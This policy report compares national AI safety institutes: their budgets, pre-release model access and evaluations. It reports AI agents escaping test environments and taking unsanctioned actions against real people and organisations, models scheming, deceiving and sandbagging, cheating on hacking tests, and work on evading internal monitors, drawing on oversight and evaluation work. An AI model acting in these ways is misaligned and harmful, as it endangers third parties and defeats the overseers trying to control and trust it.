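The British figures below come from DSIT and AISI, and the American ones mostly from Congress and the agency that houses CAISI. The Canadian and Singaporean totals come from those governments' announcements. A figure listed as "unknown" is not necessarily zero.

| Institute | Annual budget | Multi-year or one-off money | Technical staff | Published evaluations | Known access before release |
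|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £60 million (2026–27 plan) | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, which includes the annual sum | More than 100 (June 2026) | Many, including tests of leading US models (to December 2026) | Core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (July 2026) |
| US: CAISI | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | $10 million loan over two years | Unknown | Joint tests with AISI (2024); Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (2026) | Agreements with five US companies (May 2026) |
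| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million over five years (announced 2024) | Unknown | Joint exercises on released models (2025) | Unknown |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises (2025) | Unknown |
| Singapore | Unknown | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts the institute (announced 2022) | Unknown | Joint exercises (2024 and 2025) | Unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises (2025) | Unknown |
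| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises (2025) | Offer from OpenAI (2026); no confirmed test |

Among the six institutes outside the US, only AISI received Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, which partly fills the last column.

### A small budget in the labs' home country

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, states that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two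 previous years.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding higher, at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Some of that money may have arrived earlier. The General Services Administration's (GSA) *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) listed the award in July 2024 as part of a $13.8 million package for two departments. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $4.3 million from the GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025 and nothing in 2026. The 2025 money may have been an instalment of the same award.

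Estimates of the funding gap with Britain differ because they use different totals. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which fits £66 million against $15 million. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which fits £60 million against $10 million.

CAISI's headcount is less certain, but Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI has about 200 people, roughly half of them technical, so CAISI probably has at most 65 or so, and perhaps only about 30 if the comparison covers just technical staff. Its staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI and founded the research centre from which METR later split off.

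On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had first signed in 2024, had renegotiated their terms to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

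On these measures CAISI's access looks at least as good as AISI's. CAISI has agreements with five companies, including the three that the British government says give AISI their core models. It also counts more evaluations than the 30 models AISI tested between 2023 and 2025, but one model can go through several evaluations. An agreement with xAI also doesn't prove that xAI has handed anything over. CAISI has published so few of its results that outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests were.

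All five companies operate under American law, and the US government has shown that it can hurt them by other means. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic's models. Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI during this period. A company facing such pressure has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, whatever it thinks of the scientists who run it.

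CAISI can also offer American companies help against foreign regulation, which no foreign institute would offer. Its official remit, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

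The agreements have outlasted considerable turmoil. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all five companies as partners when Raman took over as acting director. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department had deleted its announcement of the May agreements within a week, but there is no sign that it cancelled the agreements. In October the administration was planning to put three of the centre's senior officials under White House management, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If access depended mainly on trust in a stable technical team, these events would have given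 the companies ample reason to reduce it.

### Access without visible influence

CAISI's standing is lower if it includes how its findings are used. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before government restrictions took it offline, but the test results had little effect on the decision to restrict it. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers.

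The missing credits could have innocent explanations. CAISI concentrates on capabilities that threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and it may pass its findings to companies in private. It has also had less freedom to talk about its work. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to stop publishing assessments of leading models. The order can't have covered everything, because CAISI's website includes its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April. The public can therefore read the US government's assessments of Chinese models but learns little about American ones.

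Still, this is the best evidence in the comparison that AISI's money makes a difference. An institute's budget may affect what it does with a model more than whether it gets access to one. CAISI has access too, but AISI has a team large enough to spend weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, and the companies report what the team finds.

A requested increase in CAISI's budget could soon test this. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, though Congress cites a current budget of $10 million. The extra $17 million accounts for the whole planned increase in NIST's AI budget, from $56 million to $73 million, so most of the 34 extra AI posts in the request are presumably for CAISI. Even with the increase, CAISI would have about a third of AISI's budget.

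A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI needs resources to recruit experts who could easily earn more at a company. The request was still before Congress in June, and AP was still reporting funding of $10 million a year in November.

The strongest legal right to see a model might go to an intelligence agency rather than to CAISI. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which gave Washington its claim to test first, set up a voluntary framework. Officials finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would make reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,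 CISA Resources*, developers would have to give their models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension.

### Legal power in Brussels

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

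Until then, the Commission relied on companies' goodwill, with little success. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, which AISI had already tested, but they had not yet discussed access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for the model.

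The prospect of enforcement therefore didn't persuade Anthropic to provide access to Mythos, even though the Act was already law and the company knew when the powers would take effect. That counts against the idea that labs give access to whichever government is about to regulate them. OpenAI's offer fits the idea better, but OpenAI may have wanted to look more helpful than Anthropic.

The Commission also hadn't decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would receive OpenAI's model. When reporters asked how it would keep such a model safe, Regnier promised precautions but gave no details. A lab worried about theft would want these questions settled before sharing anything, and AISI had been working on them since 2023. If technical credibility earns access, we would expect Anthropic to hold back from the Commission, but this doesn't prove that it did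 so for that reason.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. 24 August seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

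Some of the requests asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright law. The Commission hasn't officially named the developers that received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which closely matches Mondaq's description of the August batch.

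Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to this account, the Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

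It is unclear how far a recipient could have refused. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about a finished AI system, but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For the underlying models, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents, and Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient.

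As of early December 2026, the Office was not confirmed to have used that power or tested a model before its release, and the companies' replies were not public. So far, legal power seems to have produced only paperwork. The Office may be preparing to do more, since it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator, particularly one that has to exhaust milder measures before it can defend stronger ones in court.

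The Act may also be weakest before a model launches, when AISI's access is most useful. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the two summer incidents. Both happened during testing, and much of the Act applies to models already placed on the European market. If a court read the Act narrowly, the Commission could examine a model thoroughly after launch but would still need the developer's cooperation beforehand. Stan's description of the powers suggests a broader reading, but nobody has yet tested either one.

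Even an undisputed right to test wouldn't guarantee the help AISI gets, because a company could supply only what the law requires. Cyber tests like AISI's need model versions without the usual filters, engineers who can fix a broken connection, and enough computing capacity for long attempts. A regulator could perhaps demand all of this, but only if it had staff who knew what to ask for.

### What Canada's money buys

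Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, a year after Britain, with C$50 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is close to the US CAISI's annual budget and less than a tenth of AISI's.

Part of the money pays for university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and part for projects at the National Research Council, a government laboratory. The institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI leads. This is good value for a small institute, because its researchers can work on the same problems as AISI's without the cost of a large testing team.

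Its evaluation work has also relied on collaboration. In 2025 it joined Singapore, Japan, Britain and others in testing two openly published models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The participants translated thousands of prompts and checked whether the models' safeguards worked as well in Korean or Swahili as in English. They found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English and that people had to check the automated scoring. A later exercise covered AI agents, with separate work on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

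A team working only in English would have missed some of these results, and a lab that sells its models worldwide could learn from them. But none of this work required an unreleased model, because anyone can download Mistral Large and Gemma 2. AISI's first published results also came from released models, so Canada's institute may be at an earlier stage of the same development. It also may not get further, since a budget of C$10 million a year leaves little for cyber ranges that take specialists five months to build.

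It is unknown whether any lab has privately given the Canadian institute an unreleased model. The institute didn't receive Mythos in April 2026, although Canada shares intelligence with the US and Britain through the Five Eyes alliance. This weakens the simplest version of the intelligence explanation, since being a close ally wasn't enough. AISI's links to GCHQ may still matter more to a lab than Canada's equivalent.

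### Testers without a government

METR and Apollo Research have no public budget on AISI's scale, no legal powers and no prime minister to contact companies on their behalf. Both have still tested frontier models before release, and METR began doing so before Britain's taskforce existed. When OpenAI launched o1 in December 2024, it reported tests by both organisations alongside those of the British and American institutes. METR had tested how well the model could work on its own, and Apollo had tested whether it would scheme, meaning pursue a hidden goal while deceiving its developers.

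Their findings have sometimes gone beyond listing bugs. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic included that advice in the document it published at launch, and released a later version in which it said the underlying fault was largely fixed. This is a strong case of standing, by the definition that fits AISI, because Apollo saw the model early and Anthropic publicly acknowledged an embarrassing result.

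For its report on GPT-5 the same year, METR got access to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI normally hides from customers. This is arguably deeper access than a tester gets from questions and answers alone.

These cases show that labs will give access to unreleased models to groups that can't compel them to do so and that spend far less than AISI. Credibility and the labs' self-interest could both explain this. Apollo and METR each built a reputation for one difficult kind of test, and the labs could use the results to support their safety claims. Personal connections may also have helped, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI.

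A private tester is also in a weaker position if a company takes offence, because it can't easily replace that lab's cooperation with another's. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to take over from government. He has an interest in that argument because he is promoting a bill for government reviews, but DSIT made much the same point when it founded AISI. These limits are real for biological weapons and some cyber tests, but much less so for tests of deception or software engineering skill.

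AISI differs from these testers mainly in testing for a wider range of dangers, and a team with a charity's income probably could not cover so many.

### Why seven institutes can't isolate the effect of money

The US and Canada are the closest match in the table. Their institutes have similar annual budgets and work mainly in English, and both countries belong to the same intelligence alliance. The US institute, CAISI, has agreements with five leading companies, while Canada's has no known agreements of this kind. Money can't explain that difference, so the location of the labs probably explains much of it, and CAISI's earlier start and well-known staff probably helped.

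Comparing Britain with Canada is less helpful because they differ in more than money. Both are foreign allies of the US, and AISI has more than ten times the money of Canada's institute and far more access, which fits the resource explanation. Britain also has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, opened its institute a year earlier and had the labs' promises from 2023. Any of these could have produced the gap in access, and they reinforced one another.

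Japan, Singapore and South Korea also differ from Britain in that none belongs to the Five Eyes, and all three opened their institutes after the first British tests were planned. Japanese and Korean testers do much of their work in languages that matter less to an American lab preparing a launch, although they may find faults that English-speaking testers overlook. Even with ten times its present budget, Japan's institute might still get access to a model later than AISI, simply because the labs already had an arrangement with AISI and saw little reason to make another.

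There are at least five plausible causes and only seven institutes, so no statistical method could separate the effects of each cause, even if every cell in the table had a figure. The last column also records only what governments and companies choose to announce, so an institute that tests quietly looks the same as one that labs ignore. CAISI would look much less successful if NIST had never published the number of its evaluations.

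CAISI, METR and Apollo have all had early access without a large budget, which rules out the strongest version of the resource argument, that one is necessary. A narrower version could still be true, in which a foreign government that hosts few of the labs and can't threaten the rest needs an unusually good team to make working with it worthwhile for them. AISI is the only clear example of such a government body with broad early access, so the table can't show whether another country could get the same access by spending more. A better test would be for Canada to multiply its institute's budget while its alliances and its distance from the labs stayed the same.

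## December 2025 to August 2026: what the research produced and how companies used it

A lab has little reason to care about AISI's budget or headcount unless they lead to work the lab can use. AISI published a good deal of work between December 2025 and August 2026, and the labs' responses test AISI's technical credibility more directly than any comparison between countries does.

### Forty posts in eight months

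AISI published 40 posts on its blog, the fullest public list of its output, from 4 December 2025 to 4 August 2026. The table sorts the posts by main subject.

| Kind of post | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of what models can do or how they behave | 16 | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 |
| Other research | 9 | Political persuasion; oversight of AI agents |
| Software and engineering | 3 | Inspect Scout, for analysing the records of tests |
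| Partnerships, grants, guidance and news | 11 | Agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Incident report | 1 | The July 2026 cyber tests |

The sorting is rough. SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI agents can break out of closed test environments, counts here as an evaluation but could equally count as a tool. The total leaves out optstop, the software that ends test runs early, because its undated announcement may have come in September. Some posts announce a long study and others a short agreement, so the numbers are a better guide to what AISI works on than to how much it does.

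The blog also omits results that AISI shared privately. Until December 2025, AISI shared most of its results this way, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Only one of the 40 posts announces a paper in a scientific journal: AISI's study of how conversational AI persuades people, which *Science* published in December 2025. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports more than 76,000 participants. According to The Indian Express, the researchers found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions. A journal's reviewers work for neither AISI nor the labs, so this study had an outside check that most of AISI's evaluations lack. The article was not AISI's only peer-reviewed work, since AISI also presented research that winter at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that reviews the papers it accepts.

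The evidence on AISI's software is thinner. Beaumont said that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its companion tools. He called them the most widely used government-backed tools of their kind, but he didn't name the users, and few governments make such tools. A lab can also use Inspect without giving AISI anything in return. Inspect may still help AISI a little with access, because engineers who already run it would find AISI's tests easier to understand and connect to their own systems.

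AISI funds outside researchers through grants. In February 2026 its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects and raised its total funding to £27 million, some of it from partners. That averages at most £450,000 per project.

Comparing the subjects of AISI's research and the labs' safety research is more useful than comparing counts. Counts would mean little because labs spread their research across papers, blogs and launch documents, and joint studies would appear in both totals. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from one of the company's safety teams, covers many of the same subjects as AISI's research, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and overseeing agents that may not cooperate.

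Companies can apply the results to their own systems. Google DeepMind, for example, has built monitoring into AI agents that its staff use. AISI cannot do this, but it can run models from competing companies through the same tests and publish the comparison. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. A lab could also test Kimi K3, but its customers might not believe a ranking that put its own product first.

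### Two years of test results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, is the broadest evaluation AISI has released. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

| Subject | Earlier result | Best or later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | About 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
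| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to get round one system's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The experts, who had PhDs or similar experience, scored only 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scored 60% higher than they did got about 61%. In another AISI test, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure as people who used only the internet. The margin of error was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9 times.

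In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). Anyone who planned around the December figure would have had too little time to prepare, though AISI had warned that its methods might underestimate what models could do. Correcting the estimate within weeks probably did AISI's reputation more good than defending the old number would have.

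The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the rise from minutes to hours in the time needed to break safeguards as a roughly 40-fold improvement between "model generations". This left out the limits of AISI's result, which came from comparing two systems on biological misuse, one of the dangers that companies defend against most heavily. A method that was already public worked against the weaker system. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and at other companies.

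AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack successfully. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard capability test accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. A lab's safety team could cite that result when asking managers for more funding.

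AISI didn't rank companies or name the two systems in the safeguard comparison, saying it wanted to show general trends. Anonymity also makes it easier for a lab to share a weak product, because the tester won't embarrass it publicly. But without names, customers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and outsiders can't check whether a particular lab improved after AISI reported a fault.

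The same research shows where limited access hinders AISI. The institute tried to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. For small models, detectors that read the model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while detectors that saw only its written output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both kinds did worse on a larger model with a more complicated task. If a lab lets AISI see only a model's answers, AISI has to rely on output-only detectors, which were the first to lose accuracy.

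### Do companies fix what AISI finds?

Most statements that labs act on AISI's findings come from the British side. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. He didn't give a total or describe any of the fixes. Beaumont was slightly more specific, writing that safeguard tests with the same two companies had revealed dozens of weaknesses. Both men had an interest in presenting the institute as useful.

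OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed part of this by crediting AISI in their launch documents. They had little reason to do so unless the work was real. But the credits don't show how much each fault mattered, or whether the company would have gone ahead with the launch if AISI had found the fault too late to fix.

Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023. It also announces an agreement to extend this work to basic research, including joint papers and shared access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The planned subjects were monitoring a model's reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy.

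AISI's own account is more modest. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared access to data and ideas but not to models, perhaps because AISI already had models to test. Neither account states whether AISI can examine the weights or gives an example of a fault that Google DeepMind fixed after an AISI test. The agreement is good evidence that the company's researchers find AISI worth working with, but it provides little evidence about whether AISI's tests change the company's products.

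It was also part of a larger deal. On the same day, DSIT and Google DeepMind published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which covers security, scientific research and the government's plan to expand AI in Britain. Beaumont mentioned broader government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with AISI. A company that wants good relations with the British government may accept such a commitment whatever it thinks of the tests.

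A bargain of this kind can explain why a company promises to cooperate, but it is a weaker explanation for why its engineers would let AISI attack their internal defences. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from testing frontier labs' internal monitors, the systems a company uses to watch what AI agents do inside it. Knowing how to evade a monitor could help someone do harm, so a lab would want to be confident that the testers were discreet. Google DeepMind's safety team also reported studying the practical problems of such monitoring with AISI. This work brings labs less publicity than a launch evaluation can, so their participation suggests that some of them find AISI's skills useful.

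Microsoft announced a partnership with AISI on 5 May 2026 to work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. Microsoft's motives are harder to judge. It may have admired both institutes, but the timing fits at least as well with a wish to satisfy the UK and US governments at once.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, because it feared people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws. It gave the model to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. AISI, reportedly the only government body outside the US to receive it for safety testing, published its findings six days after the announcement.

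AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it first gave the model hacking puzzles in which it had to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, and no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI then tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over, so a failure at any stage could stop the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

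The model did not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack the equipment.

A month later, Anthropic let AISI test a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts at each, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% on The Last Ones and from about 7% to 65% on Cooling Tower. The first complete run through Cooling Tower is therefore clearer evidence of progress than the higher score on The Last Ones.

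The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

This is the strongest evidence that technical credibility earns AISI access. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous to release to the public, so sharing it was riskier than sharing an ordinary product. It still shared the model with AISI, but not with Canada's institute or the European Commission, even though the Commission was due to gain legal powers.

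AISI was also ready to test Mythos Preview. It had published results from its two simulated networks shortly before the model appeared, and could compare the model's score on The Last Ones with those of eight earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without the networks and those earlier results, a tester might have needed months to reach a meaningful result. AISI was prepared because it had hired specialists and had the money to keep them.

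Anthropic had its own reasons to want an outside test, since a company that makes alarming claims about its product benefits when a government confirms them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. The law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded in *That Mythos moment* that AISI had confirmed some of the substance behind Anthropic's claims.

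But if security experts had thought AISI's tests were poor, its confirmation would have done little for Anthropic. So the company's self-interest partly depends on AISI's credibility and doesn't replace it as an explanation. Self-interest does mean that Anthropic might have been less willing to cooperate if it had expected an embarrassing result.

AISI's intelligence links are a more serious rival explanation. Mythos Preview was alarming because of its hacking ability, and AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic may have wanted to warn British security officials and seen AISI as the natural way to reach them.

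The claim that no other foreign government body received the model also covers only safety testing, so another government could have had it to protect its own systems. Despite these doubts, the most plausible account is that Anthropic had several reasons to want a British government test, and that AISI's prepared tests made the request worth granting.

### The July 2026 tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, listed 19 such actions, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating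 dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening its controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests.

The episode hurt AISI's reputation for competence in security, which labs need from a tester as well as technical skill. AISI had given very capable models open internet access without any system designed to monitor them as they worked. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. In some runs, AISI had also set the task up wrongly, so that it appeared impossible to complete within the rules. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access for weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider.

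In April, AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and found that the agent could still work out which organisation was running it and identify one of the people involved. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. It therefore knew that agents looked for routes their testers hadn't intended, but it had not yet designed its own tests to account for this.

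Other testers made similar mistakes that summer. Anthropic's models reached outside systems after a third party's test environment was misconfigured, and OpenAI disclosed another incident at Irregular, AISI's partner in the March study of token budgets. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert and planned an independent review by METR. A lab comparing testers would have found few with a clean record, and disclosing its incident quickly probably helped AISI.

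After later work, some of the blame shifted from the tester to the model. Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In a separate analysis published on the same day in October, AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told repeatedly that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

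The finding that a plain warning doesn't stop its model is valuable to Anthropic. But the company added that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). If so, Anthropic's monitoring was better than AISI's in July, and a lab may wonder why it should send a model to an institute that monitors it less well than the lab does.

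Anthropic publicly thanked AISI, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, and OpenAI wrote that it looked forward to continuing the collaboration. These statements are weak evidence of trust, because both companies had just disclosed failures in other tests and could not credibly criticize a government institute.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI planned to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses testers' requests for internet access. AISI might therefore keep its access to OpenAI's models but have less freedom in how it tests them. Reuters reported that Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic was responding to its own three incidents, so the suspension doesn't show how it judged AISI.

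AISI discovered the behaviour by accident, through a failure in its own precautions. Some of the press treated the incident as a success anyway, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* was too generous in presenting it as proof that Britain needed the institute. The discovery still mattered because the UK government had said in December 2025 that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later, AISI had documented a model deceiving real people without anyone telling it to.

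AISI then used what it had learned to design a safer test. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI had let AISI test Astra before release, which suggests that the company still trusted AISI after the July failure. Anthropic's view is harder to infer, because the White House had asked for new models to be withheld before AISI could receive Mythos 5.1.

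## September to December 2026: the White House request, the gap in access and new money

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". AISI had tested earlier Mythos models but did not get this one. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more domestic and international partners. So Anthropic was already coordinating foreign access with Washington more than three weeks before the press reported any White House request.

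That month Henry de Zoete, AISI's director since August, wrote about the missing model to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at release that no organisation outside the US had the model. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that Anthropic had given no explanation. Both accounts can be true, because AISI could know that Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation without knowing why.

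De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. This was a more modest claim than Narayan's statement to Parliament in July that AISI received "recent core frontier models" from all three leading labs.

### The request

On 22 September, Andy Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York. During the trip, Burnham argued that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety worldwide, and told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

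Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person with knowledge of the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the evidence for the request is fairly good, but it is unclear when Washington made it.

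The American official said the US wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before partners received them. Mint reported that the official also pointed out that the developers were American and described the review as existing policy for "every new frontier model". The security argument is plausible, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each extra organisation with access is another place the model could leak from. According to a congressman quoted in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the executive order of June 2026 had also told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, so the Americans had their own tests to run first.

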